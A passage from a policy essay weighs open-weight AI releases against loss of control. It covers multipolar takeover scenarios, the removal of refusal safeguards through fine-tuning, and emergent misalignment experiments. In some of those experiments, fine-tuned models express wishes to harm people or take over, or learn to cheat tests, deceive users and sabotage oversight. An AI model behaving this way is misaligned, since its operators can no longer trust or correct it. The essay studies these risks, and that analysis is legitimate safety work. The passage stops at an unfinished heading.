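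Adaptation works less well for sudden or unfamiliar harms. Bernardi and colleagues cite declines in smoking and pedestrian accidents in the United Kingdom as successful adaptation, but those improvements took decades, and an adaptation buffer may last only months. Their examples also include people gradually losing control to AI decision-makers, though they do not claim that the measures they suggest would work. Toner excludes loss of control from her argument. She says people have long experience of others misusing dangerous tools, but none of machines more capable than themselves. She would be pessimistic about society's chances even against misuse if several new threats arrived within a few years.

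### Defence when nobody is far ahead

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more hopeful about defending against AI itself. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticizes a well-known scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's darker ending, a misaligned superintelligence releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objects that the AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put air filters and virus sensors in buildings.

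He estimates that better air could cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. Each case of a disease as contagious as measles, which might otherwise infect 15 people, would then infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out.

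That calculation assumes that everyone has the protection. If it makes each covered person 18 times less likely to catch the disease, and people mix evenly, about 99% of people would need it to stop a disease in which each case infects 15 others. About 71% would be enough if each case infects three. So a defence can also depend on wide adoption, although people have a much better reason to adopt something that protects them than a safeguard that restricts them.

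Buterin also expects cybersecurity to favor defenders eventually, because software developers can use AI to find their own bugs before releasing a program. In the meantime, a bug finder that only attackers have would be dangerous. He proposes countering manipulation with personal AI assistants that are loyal to their users. He concedes that getting everyone to adopt one would be very difficult, but thinks that protecting politicians, civil servants and other key decision-makers might be enough.

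These defences work only if the hostile AI does not control local police and other physical security everywhere, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. Buterin concludes that defence is unrealistic only when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He considers hostility to open-source AI risky because spreading the technology helps keep power balanced.

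Alexander and Buterin thus want different things from the gap between the leader and its rivals, because a large lead helps if the leader is aligned and makes matters worse if it isn't. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Buterin explained how a small lead could grow. If a leader starts 10% ahead of its rival and both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader is still 10% ahead after growing a hundredfold. But if each system's growth rate rises in proportion to its capability, the leader is 11 times as capable as its rival by then.

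Kokotajlo replied that the world might survive if weaker AIs were misaligned, but not if the most powerful ones were. He feared that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned leader would lose during very rapid progress. He would be more optimistic if several companies were within three months of each other, but he expected the alignment tax to set careful companies back by more than that. Tom Davidson answered in the same discussion that six months mattered little, because both a takeover and the defences against it would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build.

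Abram Demski made the more basic objection that if the best AIs are all misaligned and working together, they will also design the defences, and can design them badly. Davidson thought that human experts might notice the gaps, but Kokotajlo doubted that they would agree on what the gaps meant. Buterin's argument is much stronger if at least one strong AI is trustworthy, so it still needs someone to solve alignment, though perhaps not the leader.

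### Why a safe AI might fail to stop an unsafe one

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steven Byrnes (2022) argues that even an aligned and powerful AI would often fail to protect the world. He says that attack may be easier than defence, that people may not trust the AI with the power it would need, and that it may lack the resources. He also thinks responsible operators will be reluctant to use it aggressively, even when the surest protection is to stop a dangerous AI before anyone builds it.

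Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The remaining options are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, letting a friendly AI defend the world without accepting human correction, or building a huge defence system after a first catastrophe. He thinks all of these are unlikely to happen, partly because mistakes in carrying them out could be disastrous too.

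*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the legal limits on a defender. A private security company has few rights outside its clients' systems. Police have to wait for a crime and stay within their territory, and an army that acts abroad may start a war. A hostile AI can ignore such limits, hack into servers and steal money. But the defender has legal funding, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, so the essay doesn't treat these limits as decisive.

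The essay recommends several layers of imperfect defense. If an attack has to pass three independent layers that each stop 80% of attempts, only 0.8% get through. But the attacker can choose where to attack. Suppose success in any one of five areas, such as biology or hacking, is enough for a takeover. If defenders have an independent 95% chance of holding each area, they have only a 77% chance of holding all five. The essay judges that biology strongly favors attackers at present and that the overall balance is uncertain, so a world with many AIs could be in danger even after researchers solve alignment.

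The opposing evidence is also speculative. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* accepts that misaligned open models might spread across the internet on their own, but argues that they would gain little power by doing so and that AIs inside influential institutions are a greater danger. If this is right, an escaped open model threatens Byrnes's defenders less than a closed model they trust.

### When everyone's AI obeys

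Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) raises a worry that applies even if every AI obeys. It predicts that developers will first align AGI to follow its owners' orders, because this is easier than teaching it good values and because people in charge like power. One owner could then perform a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops anyone else from building such a system. But the first owners may lack the nerve or the ability to do this, and an attempt could lead to nuclear war.

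Without a pivotal act, AGIs that can improve themselves spread to more and more owners. Eventually one owner tells an AGI to hide, build factories in a remote place, improve itself and take over. Herd thinks the first owner to do this would probably win, so even owners who prefer peace have a reason to attack first.

The chance of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose each owner has an independent 0.1% chance of ordering an attack in a given year. With nine owners, the number of nuclear powers that Herd uses for comparison, the chance that at least one orders an attack is about 0.9% a year. With 1,000 owners, it is about 63%. Aligning an AI with its owner's wishes doesn't help, because the AI that carries out the attack is doing what its owner asked.

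Several readers disagreed. One thought it contradictory to claim both that the first attack wins and that a pivotal act is too hard, since a successful attack would itself be a pivotal act. The reply was that such an act could be possible but very bloody, and that the worst person might carry it out. Another reader argued that superhuman advisers would warn every owner that a race to attack would end in disaster. That should deter owners who fear disaster, but not one who expects to win. Other critics thought that few fields besides biotechnology favor attackers so heavily, and that defenders could expand their resources as quickly as attackers could.

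Alexander also writes that he was more afraid of open AI in 2016, when he expected progress to come from algorithms that anyone could run, which would have let every user do the work of a frontier laboratory. Now that training takes enormous computing power, he thinks that people who download a model can use it but not improve it. This is too strong, since Z.AI more than doubled its model's score on a hacking test through further training alone. But an owner without a large data center is still far from having Herd's self-improving AGI.

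Herd found none of the suggestions convincing. After the discussion, he thought people could survive for a while with a handful of such systems under a few governments, but not indefinitely. He hopes the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI will see the danger, agree to a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits widely. That solution relies on restricting access to the most capable AI, so Herd is much closer to the people who would limit releases than to Alexander.

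### Four conditions

A safety plan that doesn't rely on every deployer still needs aligned leaders, a lead that lasts, defences that arrive in time, and harms that society can contain after the first incident. Evidence could answer some of the questions about each condition, but others call for judgment.

| Condition | Empirical question | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The leading systems are aligned | Do they behave safely when they have a chance not to? | How much evidence is enough to trust them with defence? |
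| The lead lasts | How far behind are open models, and is the gap shrinking? | Will the pattern continue if progress speeds up? |
| Defences arrive in time | How many vulnerable systems are fixed before open models catch up? | Which threats should defenders prepare for first? |
| Society can contain the first harms | How quickly do attacks spread and governments respond? | How much damage is acceptable before governments act? |

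Alignment comes first because a misaligned leading model could use the other three against everyone else, and incidents at leading laboratories are already a reason not to assume alignment. Countering some kinds of misuse requires less. For example, a closed model only has to be reliable enough to find software flaws under supervision, as Claude Mythos Preview did for selected defenders.

*Open Weight Durability* (2026) gives an economic explanation for closed models' lead over open ones. It argues that open releases depend on heavy investment in AI, prestige, lax regulation and the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead. If a Chinese laboratory overtook them, it would probably stop publishing its weights, according to the post. Open models might therefore remain behind the leading developer, but a new leader could be less careful than the current ones. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*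 argues that open models should ideally trail by a year or two. If the gap closed, it proposes requiring developers to give defenders early access before publishing weights. This would protect the lead by limiting release, at least temporarily.

Yudkowsky asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. One missing product doesn't prove much, but Toner, Bernardi and Buterin mostly describe defences that somebody could build, and offer little evidence that anyone will build them fast enough. Amodei's worry about biology applies too, since six months could be enough time to build defences against hacking but nearly useless against a new virus.

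The last condition depends most on values. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander acknowledges that accepting billion-dollar hacks or anthrax deaths sounds callous, but he thinks fighting for an early ban would use up political goodwill and fail anyway. Someone could accept all of his forecasts and still refuse to let strangers die as a warning to governments. Even his reasoning favors acting early against a pandemic if the first successful attack might kill millions.

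## The case that open release spreads safety

Many supporters of open weights accept that anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. They still think open releases make the world safer on balance, because more people start with a safety-trained model and more people can study and improve it. If they are right, limits on release would leave fewer deployers with good safeguards.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, gave an early version of this view in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He expected that if everyone had full access to the most powerful AI, most people would use it "to create, and to protect".

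Many companies now support the idea. On July 24, 2026, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir signed an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter, which appears on Microsoft's site as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

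The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that outsiders can test open models and build safeguards for them, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. It gives no data for these claims. Many signatories sell the chips and hosting that open models run on, so they profit from wide use whether or not it is safe. The letter also asks a lot from policymakers but does not commit its signatories to any safety practice.

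### Safeguards that come with the download

The argument most relevant to universal adoption is that open release can make safety training the default. A laggard who built a model alone might skip safety training, which takes money and expertise, but one who downloads a safety-trained model gets that training free and will probably leave it in place. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards.

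Whether open release raises adoption of safety training depends on what users would have done otherwise. Suppose 1,000 companies download an open model and 900 keep its safety training. If 300 would otherwise have used a model with no safety training and 700 would have used a closed service, the release raises the number with safety training from 700 to 900. If only 50 would have used a model without it, the number falls from 950 to 900. In both cases, the companies that would have used a closed service also lose the provider's filters and monitoring.

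Without an open model, most companies probably wouldn't train their own. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) puts the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million, and leading models cost far more. The argument is stronger when a popular open model has poor safeguards, because a more capable one with good safeguards could draw users away and improve the defaults for everyone who switches.

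However, inherited safeguards are only as good as the developer made them, and they leave out much of what a closed service provides. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in its proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 AI experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024. Most closed services include some protection, such as content filters, but a company that deploys an open model has to find and connect its own. The available tools often duplicate each other or don't work together.

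This extra work is part of the alignment tax. Participants at the convening proposed shared open tools to reduce it. These tools could help a small business that wants to be careful but has no safety staff, though they would not help with a deployer who wants to remove the safeguards. François and colleagues focused on accidental harm and misuse by people with little skill, so their proposals don't address a capable attacker.

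Unclear responsibility is another weak point. Kapoor and colleagues found no settled norms for how the developer of an open model and its users should divide safety work. A developer may expect deployers to add filters while deployers assume the safety training is enough. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish which protections they have built and which they leave to others.

Deployers inherit an open model's flaws as well as its safeguards. If 500 products run on the same model, an attack that works on one may work on many others, and Bengio and colleagues note that the developer cannot ensure everyone installs a fix. Kapoor and colleagues hope that customization will make open models more varied, so that fewer of them fail in the same way. That is plausible for large changes, but adapting a model to draft contracts may not remove a flaw in the original.

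There appears to be no evidence that open releases have improved safety practices among developers that lag behind. The industry letter cites none, and the convening's conclusions came from expert discussion. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 index in which the developers of major open models tended to be more transparent than their closed rivals. But the index compares leading developers with each other, and a developer can be transparent about having weak safeguards.

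The thousands of models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards don't settle whether open release spreads safety either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that the hosting site Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, and it isn't clear how many of the others have working safeguards. A useful study would record what companies used before adopting an open model and check whether their refusals, filters and monitoring improved afterward.

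### Research that needs the weights

The case for open weights is much stronger in safety research. Thinking Machines says researchers know how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights. Arditi's team couldn't have found the direction that controls refusal by typing questions into a chat service.

Open weights also let researchers repeat each other's work. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers regularly retire models, which makes earlier experiments impossible to reproduce. A closed model's safeguards can also block legitimate research. One team in 2022, for example, needed a model without safety filters because its simulation of human behavior included toxic speech. Howard writes that OpenAI and Anthropic justify building frontier models partly by arguing that safety research requires access to the best ones. If their own staff need such access, outside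 researchers presumably do too.

The same research can also help attackers. They can use the refusal direction to disable refusals with little compute, and Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Much of the research, including the work by Arditi's and O'Brien's teams, didn't require the most capable models, so it would still have been possible under a rule that withheld only the most dangerous weights. Under such a rule, though, researchers would know less about whether the results hold for frontier models.

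A developer can also support research without publishing weights. Hosted fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines sells, is enough for many experiments on how safeguards weaken. For instance, Qi's team used OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning to remove the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Researchers studying a model's internals need vetted access to the weights, which Thinking Machines compares to crash testing for cars.

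| Research task | Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted access to weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how further training affects refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Examine activity inside the model | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat a study after the provider withdraws the model | No | No | Yes |
| Work without the provider's permission | No | No | Yes |

Researchers with hosted or vetted access depend on the provider, which chooses whom to admit, may be able to see what they are doing, and can end their access. This is a problem for anyone whose results might embarrass the provider. Ordinary business decisions can also stop the work. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027, and nobody will be able to start another experiment like Qi's on that service after that. A government institute could choose the researchers instead, but it would need either cooperation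 from the provider or legal power over it.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The industry letter compares open weights to open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. François and colleagues make a similar comparison with open-source security tools. They quote the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which says most security experts think such tools help defenders more than they help attackers, who often get hold of tools anyway.

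The comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and publish a correction. Nobody can yet read a model's weights this way, so researchers find many flaws by testing and may not know how to repair them. Three years after Qi's team removed safety training with ten examples, developers still have no reliable way to prevent such removal. Wider study doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a flaw, though Bengio and colleagues think it makes this more likely.

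Public testing might improve the next release. François and colleagues say that where regulation is absent or unsettled, reputation is often a key reason to adopt safety measures. Outsiders can test an open model without the developer's consent and show that a safeguard is weak, so a careless developer risks more damage to its reputation. That risk encourages better safeguards only if customers care about the test results.

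Holding the weights also protects a deployer from unwelcome updates. When an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more flattering in April 2025, users got the new version whether they wanted it or not. A company running an open model could have tested the new version before switching to it. However, this control also lets deployers ignore good updates.

Thinking Machines gives two examples of how defenders can use models they can adapt. The winners of a government-backed cybersecurity contest fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws, and OpenAI turned its open gpt-oss models into classifiers that check content against a written policy. Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But in Anthropic's response to the letter, he disputes that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and he thinks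 the opposite is at least as likely.

Defenders don't always need public weights, as Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview showed. But Anthropic chose who got access, and a small hospital or a foreign water company would have had little chance of being selected. This is a good reason to widen access to defensive tools, but it justifies publishing the weights only if hosted access can't reach the same people.

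### Where restricted users might go

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, considers what would happen if governments restricted open models without offering a monitored alternative. Gomes expects users would turn to unapproved tools or to suppliers outside Western regulation, where oversight is weaker. The paper cites a finding that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with GPUs, the chips that run large AI models. Organisations elsewhere often have to choose between running small models locally and sending their data abroad.

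The evidence for this is mostly indirect. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both cases involve people evading restrictions, but neither concerns open weights. An employee who secretly uses a public chatbot may well be using a closed model with its safeguards on.

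The effect of a government restriction also depends on whether it covers use or release. Businesses can easily evade a ban on using a public model by downloading it in secret or hiring a foreign supplier. Users can't get an unpublished model in these ways, but they may choose a rival's model instead, so the risk depends on whether a less careful developer offers something similar.

Gomes proposes openness with limits. The paper suggests building tamper-resistant monitoring into AI chips, starting with three rules. Chips would keep a signed record of training runs above a certain size, tie the most capable models to approved installations, and regularly confirm that they were following the rules.

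These rules are poorly suited to the problem of stripped models. Gomes criticizes European regulation because removing safeguards takes too little computing power to trigger its obligations, but a record of only large training runs would have the same gap. Older chips without the monitoring would also remain in use for years. If a model ran only on approved installations, anyone might be able to download it but not use it freely, so for the most capable models the proposal comes close to the restrictions the paper warns against.

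Howard's essay was a response to a proposal to license frontier models, and its main objection is that restriction would concentrate power. Howard argues that someone with a full model can do far more than someone using a limited service, so licensing would give a few companies, and anyone who stole from them, an enormous advantage that could make them more powerful than any state. Howard would regulate dangerous uses of AI instead of its development, but admits that an open model can never offer the same safety guarantees as an approved closed one.

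Publishing weights would probably spread power less than Howard hopes, because running and improving the strongest models takes a lot of hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance is in the United States. Kapoor and colleagues think open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among chip and cloud companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the effect of open releases on market concentration as a key gap in the evidence.

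Universal safeguard adoption would be easier with three AI companies than with thousands of deployers. People who fear concentrated power can accept this and still think that leaving AI to three companies is too dangerous, especially if they don't trust those companies or the governments that oversee them. This is a serious reason to favor open weights, but not a reason to expect more deployers to keep their safeguards.

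### Small risks that add up

Supporters of open release also complain that critics blame it for dangers that already exist. A model that repeats facts from Wikipedia, for instance, adds little to what a criminal could find alone. Kapoor and colleagues therefore assess marginal risk, the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create beyond closed models or existing technology:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

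To estimate the risk that open models add, an analyst first specifies who might attack and how, then assesses the existing threat and defences. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse and considers how easily defences could adapt. Finally, the analyst states any assumptions and remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues found that open models pose a considerable marginal risk for faked sexual images. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but someone can fine-tune an open image model on a particular victim and share it with people who have no editing skills. The researchers judged the risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low in 2024, because defenders had similar tools and no attackers were known to have succeeded with open models. They assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and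 defenders, which is harder to believe after GLM-5.3.

They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of these steps. Those six studies therefore hadn't shown how much open models added to the risks, though this doesn't mean the risks were low.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models and each expects the other to publish. Each can calculate that its own release has a marginal risk of zero, so both publish, and the world is more dangerous than if neither had published.

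Marginal risk can also stay low while total risk grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year and each new open model adds half a percentage point. After ten releases, the chance is 6% a year, although every developer can show its own model added very little. The chance of at least one attack in a decade is about 10% at the original rate and about 46% at the new one. If society had set a limit of 3% a year, the fifth release would have pushed the risk past it, even though that release added no more than the first.

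The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, warns of this kind of accumulation, which it describes as a "boiling frog" scenario, and calls for a fixed limit. It adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low as models improve. In the example, defences that removed half a percentage point after each release would hold the risk at 1%, but somebody would have to build them that fast every time.

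Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, with lighter checks for those well below that level. This saves effort, but the best closed models keep improving, so a model that gets light checks today might have needed the strictest ones two years ago. Tse and colleagues also note that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

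Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. They also set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. So even a thorough assessment of marginal risk by their method wouldn't settle whether models stripped of their safeguards make people more likely to lose control of AI.

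## Whether removed safeguards raise the risk of losing control

Most of the evidence about models with their safeguards removed concerns misuse. Loss of control is a different failure, in which AI systems act against people's intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. It could happen suddenly or over many years. A model that never refuses is, if anything, more obedient, so research on removing refusals provides little evidence about this danger.

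### A risk the framework leaves out

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they identify for open models. They see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes this risk worse than keeping a model closed does, and they will add it if such evidence appears. However, they include loss of control in the red lines that should stop a release.

Their framework also supports much of the opposing case. Tse and colleagues write that fine-tuning by the wider community produces new behaviors and makes a model less predictable. Frontier models are also getting better at telling tests from real use, so a developer's pre-release checks may miss problems. Each fine-tuned version is a slightly different model that perhaps nobody has tested for misalignment, and nobody can recall it.

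Suppose, for illustration, that one version in 10,000 would work against its deployer without its maker noticing. With 5,000 independent versions, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39%, and with 50,000 it is over 99%. Versions of the same model are not independent, however, because a hidden flaw in the original could affect most of them. One misaligned version on somebody's laptop would not be a catastrophe, but Carlsmith worries that many such systems could add up to one, even if each does limited harm and nobody coordinates them.

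Tse and colleagues may be right about the state of the evidence, but this is less reassuring because no one is in a position to collect it. If a company's private copy of a model misbehaved, outsiders would probably learn of it only if the company noticed and disclosed it. Laboratory experiments are more informative for now.

### From bad code to bad conduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The examples had nothing to do with violence or power, but when the researchers asked the model about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way, so the flawed code, not fine-tuning in general, was responsible.

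The rate depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% rate came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect wasn't limited to code. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After learning to give wrong advice about cars, the model suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice had no such effect in any subject. Subtle mistakes had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, and a business is more likely to overlook them.

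Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate the many kinds of people who write or appear in its training text, including villains and people who give terrible advice as a joke. When the model is fine-tuned on bad answers, imitating such a character makes those answers more probable and so reduces the loss. The model has also learned the character's other habits, so it begins to show those along with the bad advice.

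To test this, Wang and colleagues looked for features, patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. One feature was most active on the speech of toxic characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed their bad behavior. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with four open-weight models. By adjusting single features, they got misaligned answers from normal models up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. Anyone with a model's weights could in principle make such adjustments in either direction.

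### Refusals and good conduct come apart

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, the closest model in their experiments to one stripped of its safeguards. It scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow failures, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not generally malicious. When they fine-tuned it on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version did, so refusal training had made little difference.

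A model can also start to misbehave while keeping its refusals. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. It began to give harmful answers to harmless questions, but its responses to openly harmful requests hardly changed. A model's refusals and its treatment of its user can therefore change independently, so the ease of removing refusals is, on its own, weak evidence that open models will turn against the people who run them.

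When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, a version without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary one. They also found that models that had learned to cheat on real programming problems deceived people more and were more likely to sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly malicious. Such behavior is closer to a loss of control than talk of ruling the world is. A business could cause it by accident if it rewards an agent for passing software tests, because the agent may learn to pass them without doing the work.

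### How likely an ordinary deployer is to cause this

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Each version then completed 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what it would do to somebody who had betrayed its trust. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun. But most of the models showed no such change.

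| Fine-tuning data | Models | Broad misbehavior | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice or secure code | GPT-4o | None | Wang and colleagues |
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | 6% or 20%, depending on the questions | Betley and colleagues |
| Insecure code | 12 open-weight models | In both runs for two models, in one run for three, never for seven | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Reckless medical advice | 12 models | All 12 | Schreiber and Goldstein |
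| Code, 75% of it insecure | GPT-4o | Mild | Wang and colleagues |
| Health advice, 25% of it wrong | GPT-4o | Mild | Wang and colleagues |

The test includes questions about harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of the training, and this makes the medical result less surprising. The effect of model size is more worrying. Larger models were generally affected more, and the two that misbehaved in both runs have 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. If that pattern holds, the most capable open models will also be the easiest to misalign by accident.

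A careful deployer can often avoid this misalignment by stopping training early. In the code experiments, it usually appeared late, after a model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have prevented it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. This requires saved copies from the middle of training, which someone with the weights can make but customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service can't get. Stopping early never worked this well for medical advice, however. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that none of several training schedules tried on one narrow task clearly gave a better-behaved model without sacrificing the task.

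Researchers disagree about how easily a deployer could repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, even though the misalignment had come from training on code. In a study by Rao and colleagues, 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign the model and keep it from becoming misaligned again, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were of similar length, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and further bad advice could misalign the model again. The study covered only one model, but it is a good reason to distrust quick repairs until somebody has checked the data for accidental differences like this one.

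The risk from emergent misalignment therefore seems low for ordinary deployers, because businesses mostly try to train on correct answers, which didn't cause it. A hospital that trained a model on unchecked records might have errors in more of them than it realized, but probably not in one in four. A less reassuring result from Wang and colleagues is that the feature for toxic characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the behavioral tests still showed nothing wrong.

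These experiments also mostly measure what models say in reply to questions. A model that recommends bank robbery is alarming but easy to notice, and its deployer can stop using it. None of the experiments shows a fine-tuned model pursuing a goal over weeks or resisting an attempt to shut it down. They do show that people can change a model's character without meaning to, which makes it hard to be confident that all of the thousands of versions are safe.

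### Losing control one saving at a time

People could also lose control without any single model turning malicious. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano notes that AI is easier to train on goals people can measure. For example, a company can measure its profits far more easily than whether it improves its customers' lives. At first, people notice when the measurable goal diverges from what they want, and they correct the AI. As the systems become more complicated, people need AI to make the corrections too, and they have to give that AI a measurable goal as well. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, and a country that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily.

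Christiano's second worry is that training may produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would behave well at first to get people to rely on it. Then, during a war or a major cyberattack, many automated systems could fail at once, and people might be unable to recover. He expects that preventing this could be expensive, so societies may wait for a clear warning before paying for it. If they are good at fixing small failures, they may never see the medium-sized failure that would have alarmed them. This counts against Scott Alexander's hope that early disasters will prompt governments to act in time.

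Andrew Critch puts more of the blame on competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a world in which software learns to do managers' jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until regulators can no longer follow what they do and everyone depends on them too much to stop them. The ending is the same in a version where engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another where the banks automate quickly enough to keep up. Aligning or closing down any particular company may achieve little, because competition will push another to take the next step. Governments face the same pressure, because countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones.

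In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because these institutions need people to work and pay taxes. If AI does the work, this need disappears. Businesses that insist on strict human oversight lose to competitors that hand decisions to AI, and people gradually lose their say over what the economy produces, though they may still get richer. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every AI does what its designers intend.

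All three accounts are arguments about the future, and none measures whether companies with more oversight lose to companies with less. One reply, suggested by Christiano's own strategy-stealing assumption, is that a company with trustworthy AI could automate as much as its rivals and still serve its owners. Companies would then lose ground by keeping slow human review, but not by aligning their AI. That reply works only if the AI is trustworthy, which is what the human reviewers were there to check. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios more generally for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Progress might well be interrupted if, for example, millions of people lost their incomes and voted to stop it.

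These scenarios don't require open weights, since a company can also let an agent from a closed service run its warehouse unsupervised. But a closed provider can set a minimum standard for all its customers. Suppose three providers sold all the capable AI and each required human approval for large payments. Every customer would have to follow the rule, so none could undercut the others by skipping it. Once an equally good open model was available, a company could run its own copy without the approvals, and its competitors would feel pressure to do the same.

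### Which safeguards are worth dropping

Competition gives companies a reason to drop a safeguard only if it costs them something, and refusal training costs most of them very little. For example, a company's AI agent might handle 10,000 customer orders a month. If the model wrongly refuses 0.2% of them and staff spend 15 minutes on each refusal, that takes five hours. If staff also check a tenth of all orders, at three minutes each, the checking takes 50 hours. These numbers are invented, but the difference is probably realistic, and the time spent checking grows with every task the company gives the agent.

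| Safeguard | Cost to an ordinary business | With a closed service | With its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Usually small | Developer decides | Deployer can train it away |
| Monitoring | Software and staff | Provider watches for abuse | Deployer has to set it up |
| Human review | Staff time and delays | Mostly the customer's choice | Deployer's choice |
| Limits on what an agent can do alone | Slower work, and some tasks become impossible | Provider sets some, customer sets the rest | Deployer's choice |

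A normal business therefore has little reason to remove a model's refusals, although it may weaken them by accident when fine-tuning the model. Security companies are an exception because refusals can hinder their work. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* reports that when the hosting site Hugging Face was responding to a break-in, commercial models refused to examine the attackers' commands.

The safeguards businesses have most reason to drop, human review and limits on autonomy, are also the ones that matter most for keeping control of an agent. Anyone who runs their own copy of a model can remove both, but customers of closed services can also skip most human review. Open and closed models therefore differ less in the risk of losing control than in the risk of misuse. The remaining difference is mainly that a closed model's provider monitors it, builds in limits, and can switch it off.

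### A leading developer loses control of its agents

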